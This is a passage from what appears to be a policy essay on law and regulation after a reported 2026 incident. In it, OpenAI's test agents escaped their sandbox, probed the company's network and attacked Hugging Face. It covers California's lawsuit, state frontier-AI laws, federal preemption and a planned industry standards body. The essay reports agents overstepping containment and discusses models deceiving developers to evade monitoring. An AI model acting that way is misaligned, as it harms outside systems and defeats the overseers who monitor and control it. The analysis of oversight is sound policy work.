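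The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took against Hugging Face were one, each defendant would owe at most about $44 million. A judge could also count misleading statements. In a case about pelvic implants, California courts counted Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing materials one by one, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million.

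The state's other claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Typical examples are polluting a river and blocking a road. Nuisance law protects bystanders, whom the FTC's power over deception mostly doesn't cover.

California has used nuisance law against dangerous products before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they, or businesses they had taken over, had promoted it while knowing the danger. The state had to prove that the companies knew of the danger, but not that they meant to poison anyone. The emails warning OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring could therefore matter a great deal in this case, even though they don't prove a crime. The knowledge requirement may also be why the complaint stresses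 that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

OpenAI can reasonably argue against the nuisance claim that Hugging Face is one company, not a community, and that the attack ended in July. California argues in its complaint that any computer connected to the internet is at risk from the next escape. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint also mentions power grids, hospitals and banks. A judge may find such harms too remote from what has happened so far. Other courts have refused to extend nuisance law to new products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson for this reason.

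### What the state wants, and OpenAI's answer

Besides penalties, Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and to abate the nuisance (remove the danger). He also wants an injunction, which could have the greatest effect. A judge could forbid OpenAI to test its most capable models unless it met specific conditions on containment and monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing the training of those models, and the pause ended on 1 October. Under an injunction, the company could not decide for itself when to resume.

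OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He promised to keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry. The complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also reached real computer systems during tests. But a company cannot usually defend itself by showing that its competitors have the same problem, and no other developer has disclosed an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face.

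Republican attorneys general had already pursued OpenAI over the break-in, so the suit is hard to dismiss as a Democratic project. In June, before the break-in, Florida's attorney general had sued the company and Altman over the dangers of ChatGPT. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* called it the first such case by a state.

### The laws written for frontier developers

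California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because developers know the most about their models, the law lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and allows the state to check what they say. The report credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

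New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an earlier version defined large developers by computing power, while the final one uses revenue, as California does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's law compare as follows.

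| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of its release | A safety framework and reports on new models |
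| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

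Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places its main duties on large frontier developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require these developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company follows its published policy, a task the other two states leave to officials and whistleblowers.

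Under consumer law, a developer can avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing. SB 53 closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and manage the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's controls. They must follow their own framework or face a penalty. But the state does not set the framework's standards, so a cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little.

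The law also covers unreleased models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Employees who work on such risks can report a serious danger to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

Only some of these duties would apply to the hypothetical Northgate, even if it operated in California and its model was large enough to be covered. With no sales, it would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold unless it had a rich parent company, so it would not have to publish a framework or send the state summaries. It also would not have to publish a report on a model it never released. But it would have to report a critical safety incident, and it could not stop a worried safety researcher from going to Bonta. No federal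 power gives the government the same chance of learning about the model.

### What the laws would have required in July

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI still had no duty to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or do catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

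The text of SB 53 is less clear than that. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them do require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

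The July attack was none of these, but the remaining kind does not require a victim. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exclusion for tests applies to this category alone, and only to tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive the company, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI had to report the escape. OpenAI could reply that its agents exploited a software flaw and deceived nobody at the company, which may well defeat the argument.

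This uncertainty results partly from a compromise. Amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong but does not consider the work finished.

A shorter deadline would have made little difference in July, because the deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. The attack had been over for a week when OpenAI went public, but the company had realised only a day earlier that its agents were probably responsible. It was therefore within California's 15-day limit, and would have been within New York's 72-hour limit had that state's law been in force.

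On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found agents probing the company's own research network, and a report of that discovery might have helped Hugging Face. If the discovery had counted as a critical safety incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report to officials by 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. California's deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. New York's law would not have settled whether the discovery counted, because the definition quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contains the same test as California's, "materially increased catastrophic risk".

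The duty to follow a published framework may fit the July attack better than the duty to report it. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law even if nobody is hurt. If OpenAI's framework promised continuous monitoring that the company did not carry out, as Bonta alleges, SB 53 would allow a penalty of up to $1 million. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported a similar accusation in February over another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it. Such disputes can easily arise when a company writes its own framework.

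### California's November proposals

Two days after Bonta sued, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from an expert panel he had convened in September. They rely less on trusting developers than "trust but verify" does, and more on rules. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing while developers train, develop and deploy their models. It could also limit recursive self-improvement and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

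Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that most incidents would have to be reported within 48 hours, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24. It describes the shutdown power as several layers of intervention, more complicated than the "kill switch" in headlines. One lawyer told Newsweek that requiring such a switch was like requiring businesses to have fire extinguishers. That comparison fits a requirement to build a switch, but letting state officials use it would be a much bigger step.

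A shutdown order also depends on someone noticing the emergency in time, and nobody at OpenAI did in July. Independent monitors inside the company might have raised the alarm in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. The panel's proposal for outside checks therefore looks more useful than the shutdown switch. The monitors would resemble the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, except that the state could require every large developer to accept them.

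Newsom accused Trump of letting AI companies regulate themselves, which he compared to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The accusation overlooks the export controls and the FTC's investigation, but it is accurate about safety standards, since the federal government has set none that bind developers. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 26 November that Newsom wanted the legislature to act within a month. The proposals were not law by early December, and his term ends in early January.

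### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the order as a process by which the administration can discourage, challenge and potentially displace such laws. The order required the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Commerce was due to publish a list of those laws by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

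The order could not cancel the state laws themselves. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Federal law here includes the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and rules that agencies make under powers Congress gave them, but not a president's instructions to his own officials. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that he could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure by himself, even to meet a treaty obligation. Trump therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid or persuade Congress to displace it.

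The Justice Department's first known attempt was in Colorado. The state had passed a law, SB24-205, requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a mortgage or a university place. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect, and the department joined the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or the sexes but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

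The intervention had an effect before any judge ruled on that argument. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided whether to suspend it. A replacement bill dropped the requirement for bias audits and moved the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

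The department could not simply repeat this argument against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination. It could claim that California is interfering with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, most of them raised in other states. A free speech claim may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. California would reply that a developer's account of its own safety tests is closer to ordinary product information than to a political opinion.

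### One rule or fifty

The administration's case for a single national rule is strong in principle. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so in practice it has to satisfy the strictest state. This lets California's legislators make policy for Texans, who have no vote in California. Fifty definitions of a safety incident would create more legal work without making anyone safer. When the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate also argued that success in the AI race depends on "removing barriers to innovation and adoption". Newsom's proposals strengthen the case for a national rule, because a governor who shut down a frontier model would shut it down for users around the world.

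The states' best reply is that Congress has not passed a federal standard for them to duplicate. The California Attorney General told congressional leaders in 2025 that a technology changing this fast needs the "flexibility and responsiveness that states can provide". The states have also avoided much of the predicted chaos. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and New York rewrote its own to match California's more closely. The $500 million threshold spares small companies most of the work, and a large developer can meet both states' reporting deadlines by following the shorter one.

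California's SB 53 also allows for a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The dispute is therefore mostly about what should happen until Congress acts, and whether Congress should then replace the state laws with equivalent federal duties or simply remove them.

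### Does Trump's claim depend on the states?

Trump wrote that "we" already have tremendous power over AI companies. The state laws support this claim considerably if he meant American government as a whole, but not if he meant the federal government, because he cannot use them. His administration is also trying to get rid of some of these laws. It cannot consistently cite state powers as a reason for Congress to do nothing while asking Congress to remove them.

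On the day Trump wrote, SB 53 was the only one of the three frontier safety laws in force. The attorneys general also had their older powers over deception and nuisance, which Bonta used against OpenAI two months later. If Congress preempted the new laws but left the old ones alone, California's suit could continue. A broader clause, covering any state law as applied to AI development, might also end the suit.

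Even the narrower kind of preemption would remove duties that federal law does not impose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would no longer have to publish a safety framework, follow it, or report a critical safety incident to anyone. Federal officials could still use the Defense Production Act to demand similar information, but in January 2025 Trump ended the standing order to collect it.

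## The standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier AI developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to write their own standards. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, which is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. FINRA gets its power to police American stockbrokers from an act of Congress. The AI companies have no such legal authority, and antitrust law limits what they may agree on.

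### What OpenAI confirmed

On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump's posts, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane compared the work to airlines helping one another with safety and said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. The other two companies did not immediately comment.

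OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI traced the idea to a July proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, but gave no name, launch date or rules for the body.

All more specific details come from unnamed people, most of whom spoke to the technology news site The Information. They said the companies had discussed a standards body before Amodei published his essay on 12 September (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). That is consistent with Lehane's "several weeks". On 24 September the site reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic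 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Other outlets have mostly repeated this reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### How a federal plan became a private one

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a "federally overseen" body funded mainly by the industry, with independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train models to pass them.

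Amodei and Altman each preferred a different arrangement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three chief executives' ideas in July. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the day it opened. Altman wanted an American-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies. The planned body is private and has no government oversight, so it gives Amodei much less than he asked for.

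But the Hassabis plan had the best chance in Washington. Hassabis said he was hearing "very positive" things from the administration and hoped the body could be running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that even David Sacks, who generally opposes anything resembling a licence for AI, preferred the plan to direct government regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop the administration's version, which would put the new body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA.

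The White House circulated a draft executive order, which two people who had seen it described to the press (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Progress on the order had reportedly stopped by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

Accounts differ on why. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Zuckerberg objected when Trump phoned him in the week of 17 August, but did not ask him to drop the plan. He wanted the body's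 appointees to share Trump's preference for light regulation. Both explanations could be true, since the executives' doubts may have helped officials who already disliked the order.

*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 4 September that the White House was still considering two kinds of regulator. Three days after Trump's posts dismissed the need for new guardrails, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible ones.

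According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. One good reason for that order is that the companies know far more than officials do about testing frontier models. But it fits poorly with Trump's claim, because a government with tremendous regulatory power over these companies had left them to write the first rules.

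The stalled order could not have created an AI version of FINRA. Congress gave the SEC authority over self-regulators in the securities business, and a president cannot extend that authority to AI models on his own. He could have set up a body and urged companies to join it, but only Congress could have required them to join.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies' working name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By late September, its reported functions were:

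- to support outside testing of models before release;
- to set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- to turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- to set qualifications for outside auditors.

These rules are modest but useful, because an auditor can check a specific rule about testing sandboxes far more easily than a general promise to contain agents. The value of the incident rules would depend on whether they covered near misses, such as the probing of OpenAI's own network in June.

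The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They wanted to supplement CAISI's tests, but nobody had settled how to divide the work or avoid duplication.

Membership was also undecided. The authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment. The group did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to face assessment in the first round, but their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Stan reported that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers.

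Candidates for the leading posts reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. The people discussed for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, whom 李 describes as a board member of OpenAI's foundation. Christiano has strong safety credentials, but an adviser who sat on that board would help judge OpenAI's models.

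As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched the authority or published its rules or list of members. They have until early 2027 to meet their own target. Their plans may also have changed because of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which came five days after The Information's report and has its own provisions on outside auditors.

#### The Frontier Model Forum

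The three companies already share an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they and Microsoft announced in July 2023. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) suggested that it might be the first true AI lobby. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum funds research and helps its members exchange information, but it does not decide whether a member's model is safe enough to release. It set up a safety research fund of more than $10 million and published its working group's advice on red-teaming (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*). In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to warn one another about Chinese competitors trying to copy their models through distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to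 Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

The planned authority would come closer to doing that, through common tests and approved auditors. But a person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by setting up another organisation. That scepticism is fair, because the forum had existed for three years when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

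### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

In 1938 Congress allowed brokers' associations to register with the SEC and discipline their own members. FINRA, formed in 2007 when two older self-regulators merged, now oversees more than 3,000 firms. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) notes that the industry funds FINRA and that it is not technically part of the government.

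Suppose a brokerage has lied to its customers about fees. FINRA can demand its records and question its staff, and anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the business. If a hearing panel finds against the firm, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. It cannot resign from FINRA and stay in business, because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine up to then.

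The SEC oversees FINRA, the private body that supervises brokerage firms. It reviews FINRA's rules and can change them, overturn its penalties, or revoke its registration. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The judges doubted that the Constitution lets a private body put a company out of business without government review.

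| | FINRA | Planned AI authority, as of late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended in 1938 | Agreement among companies |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public | Undecided, with no law requiring anyone to join |
| Access to records | Members and their staff must produce documents and testify | Whatever members agree to |
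| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bans on individuals | None announced |
| Effect of expulsion | The firm can no longer deal with the public | The developer can keep selling its models |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None |
| Appeals | SEC, then a federal appeals court | None announced |

A contract could supply some of what is missing. Members could promise to open their records, pay fines and accept an arbitrator's decision, and a court would generally enforce those promises while they lasted. But a member could leave. If a developer's new model failed the authority's test a week before its launch, and a competitor had just released something better, the developer could resign from the authority, release the model and lose only its membership. A broker in a comparable position has to obey FINRA or close.

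Losing membership might hurt a developer's business if insurers or large customers began to require it. Other laws could also give the authority's rules some force. A developer that falsely advertised its compliance would risk a deception case from the FTC. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they account for industry best practices. If OpenAI wrote the authority's containment rules into its framework, the state could enforce them. But a developer that never adopted the rules would face neither risk, and the hypothetical Northgate would have no reason to join.

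### A shared test and a shared slowdown

The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing and a few similar practices as automatically illegal, and for most other agreements they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses. The Justice Department can also prosecute violations as felonies, with prison terms of up to ten years, although it usually reserves prosecution for price-fixing, bid-rigging and dividing up markets. In theory, prosecutors could therefore use part of the "CRIMINAL" power Trump mentioned against executives who agreed to slow AI down.

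A common test is normally lawful. If the three companies all check their models for knowledge of biological weapons in the same way, each still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge. The first company to pass can still sell first, and customers may find the models easier to compare. Congress encouraged this kind of cooperation in 2004 by sparing standards organisations from triple damages if they register and follow open and balanced procedures, but this does not protect the companies that take part.

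An agreement to slow down is much riskier because it removes competition. If the three companies promised that none of them would release a more capable model before June, customers would wait longer for a better product, and no company would have to fear that another would get ahead. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American car makers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The car makers settled without admitting guilt, agreeing not to conspire in this way.

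The AI companies would say that their purpose was to protect the public, but that might not help them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. Under the Sherman Act, competitors may not suppress competition on the grounds that competition is unsafe, and the case for pacing AI is very close to that argument.

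Some arrangements fall between testing models and slowing development. A compulsory 30-day test would delay every release by a month, but only as a side effect of checking the model. A pass mark that no existing model could reach would in effect be a pause. Hassabis's proposal covered both testing and slowing down, since his standards body could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary". The functions reported for the authority in September did not include coordinating a slowdown.

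Going ahead without the government makes an antitrust defense harder. The Supreme Court has sometimes held that securities law displaces antitrust law where the SEC actively supervises the securities industry. The companies could not make that argument for a private standards body with no government supervisor.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and that Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver at all.

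OpenAI's position is sound as long as the companies exchange incident reports and test methods. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and an account of how agents escape from sandboxes is similar. Lehane's airline comparison supports this kind of sharing. But American airlines pool safety data through programmes that include the Federal Aviation Administration, and they do not agree to delay one another's new routes.

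Amodei has better reason to want protection because the second step of his plan includes common limits on the rate of progress. Even talks that start with safety can turn to release dates, since companies can infer from a competitor's testing schedule when its next model is due. A cautious lawyer would want to resolve that risk before the companies meet.

On 18 September, three days after Lehane's briefing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

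Public statements alone make a weak case. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit by telephone and internet customers because similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself suggest an agreement. The law also allows competitors to lobby the government together, and Amodei's essay was partly an appeal to governments. The subscribers' best evidence may be OpenAI's confirmation that it had been meeting two of the other defendants for weeks. But Lehane described those meetings as about safety, and SpaceXAI was not said to be part of them. No ruling seems to have become public by early December, which would be normal for a suit less than three months old.

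#### The Banks–Schiff proposal and other remedies

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a limited exemption. Claims Journal reports that their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. A person familiar with the bill said that senators had added it to the annual defence bill. That gives it a better chance of passing than most AI proposals, because Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year. As of early December, there was no sign that the exemption had become law.

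The exemption would protect a warning such as "our agents got out of this sandbox through this flaw", but as described it would not cover an agreement to delay a model. It would therefore remove the smaller of the two legal risks without addressing Amodei's harder request.

Most of the antitrust experts polled by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That preference is reasonable where testing and incident reports are concerned, since a general exemption would be easy to abuse and hard to repeal. But guidance has a serious limit, because a promise by the Justice Department not to sue does not bind private customers, as the subscribers' suit illustrates.

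Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives the president a stronger tool, because its antitrust defence covers private suits as well as government ones. He could have used it to approve common standards without endorsing a slowdown. Trump's statement that the government has enough power is more accurate on this issue than on almost any other, but section 708 lets him permit companies to cooperate rather than police them, and he had shown no interest in using it.

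### The "cartel" objection

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote on 13 September that the dominant American developers were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but complained about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Competitors have misused standards bodies before. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical pipe packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable, even though the association's code was private and had real safety purposes. An AI standard could shut out rivals with less effort. A rule that developers must monitor every user and withdraw a model after a serious jailbreak would suit OpenAI, which runs its models on its own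 servers. The developer of an open model could not comply, because it can't monitor users or recall the weights.

Smaller companies may also struggle with costs that the founding companies can easily absorb. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that such rules require.

Hassabis replies that models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt, and that open-source developers would have seats on the board. The exemption largely addresses the complaint about small companies, as long as the benchmarks are updated as models improve. Otherwise, a start-up's ordinary model in 2028 might exceed a threshold written for the best models of 2026. The promise of board seats matters more to open-source developers, but the September reports do not show that the authority had kept it. Leaving open models out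 of the first round saves their developers some expense but could also let their competitors write the standards without them.

### Can an industry police itself?

FINRA has many critics, even with its legal powers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokerages as "restricted". The consultancy SLCG, which has some interest in finding fault because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, reported that FINRA applied the label to no firm in the first year. SLCG's analysis found at least 13 that deserved it.

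An AI authority would be more exposed to this problem than FINRA, which has thousands of members and does not depend on any single broker. If three companies supplied most of the authority's money and one of them broke the rules, expelling it might cost the authority a third of its budget.

Other industries offer some evidence on whether voluntary rules work. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that American chemical companies adopted after the Bhopal disaster. The programme had no real penalties at the time, and its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects and grades every American nuclear plant. The grades affect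 what operators pay for insurance, and a federal regulator that can close plants backs up the institute.

AI companies share the nuclear industry's main motive, since one developer's disaster could bring harsh rules on all of them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also argued for combining industry practices with government oversight, which they had failed to get in Washington. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports their view that industry practices developed this way could adapt quickly while preventing a "race to the bottom".

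Several critics object mainly to the standards being voluntary. Brookings, a Washington think tank, urged the G7 governments to accept the standards the companies offered but make them enforceable. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer and scientific director of the AI safety organisation LawZero, said he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, according to Kahn. He wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one, with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis had suggested such a transition, but the September plan as reported does not include one. The companies cannot make the system compulsory by themselves, because forcing a developer that refuses to join to take the tests would require a statute.

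## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump signed a safety accord with six AI companies on 29 September 2026, fifteen days after writing that AI's only guardrail was a strong president. The companies promised to put controls on their frontier models, have outsiders check those controls, and report the results to their boards. No court can enforce the accord itself. Its first deadlines fall at the end of December.

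The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has one page of text and a second page for signatures. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

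Stan also relays reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted the accord. A source gave Gold (2026) a similar account for *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, saying that Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at that dinner, a week before the signing. In August, Zuckerberg had objected to Trump about a planned AI regulator, and the accord does not create one.

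On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also called on Congress to write the new term into law. The order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The new term may still cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, while the government now uses it for ordinary chatbots too.

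### The four layers

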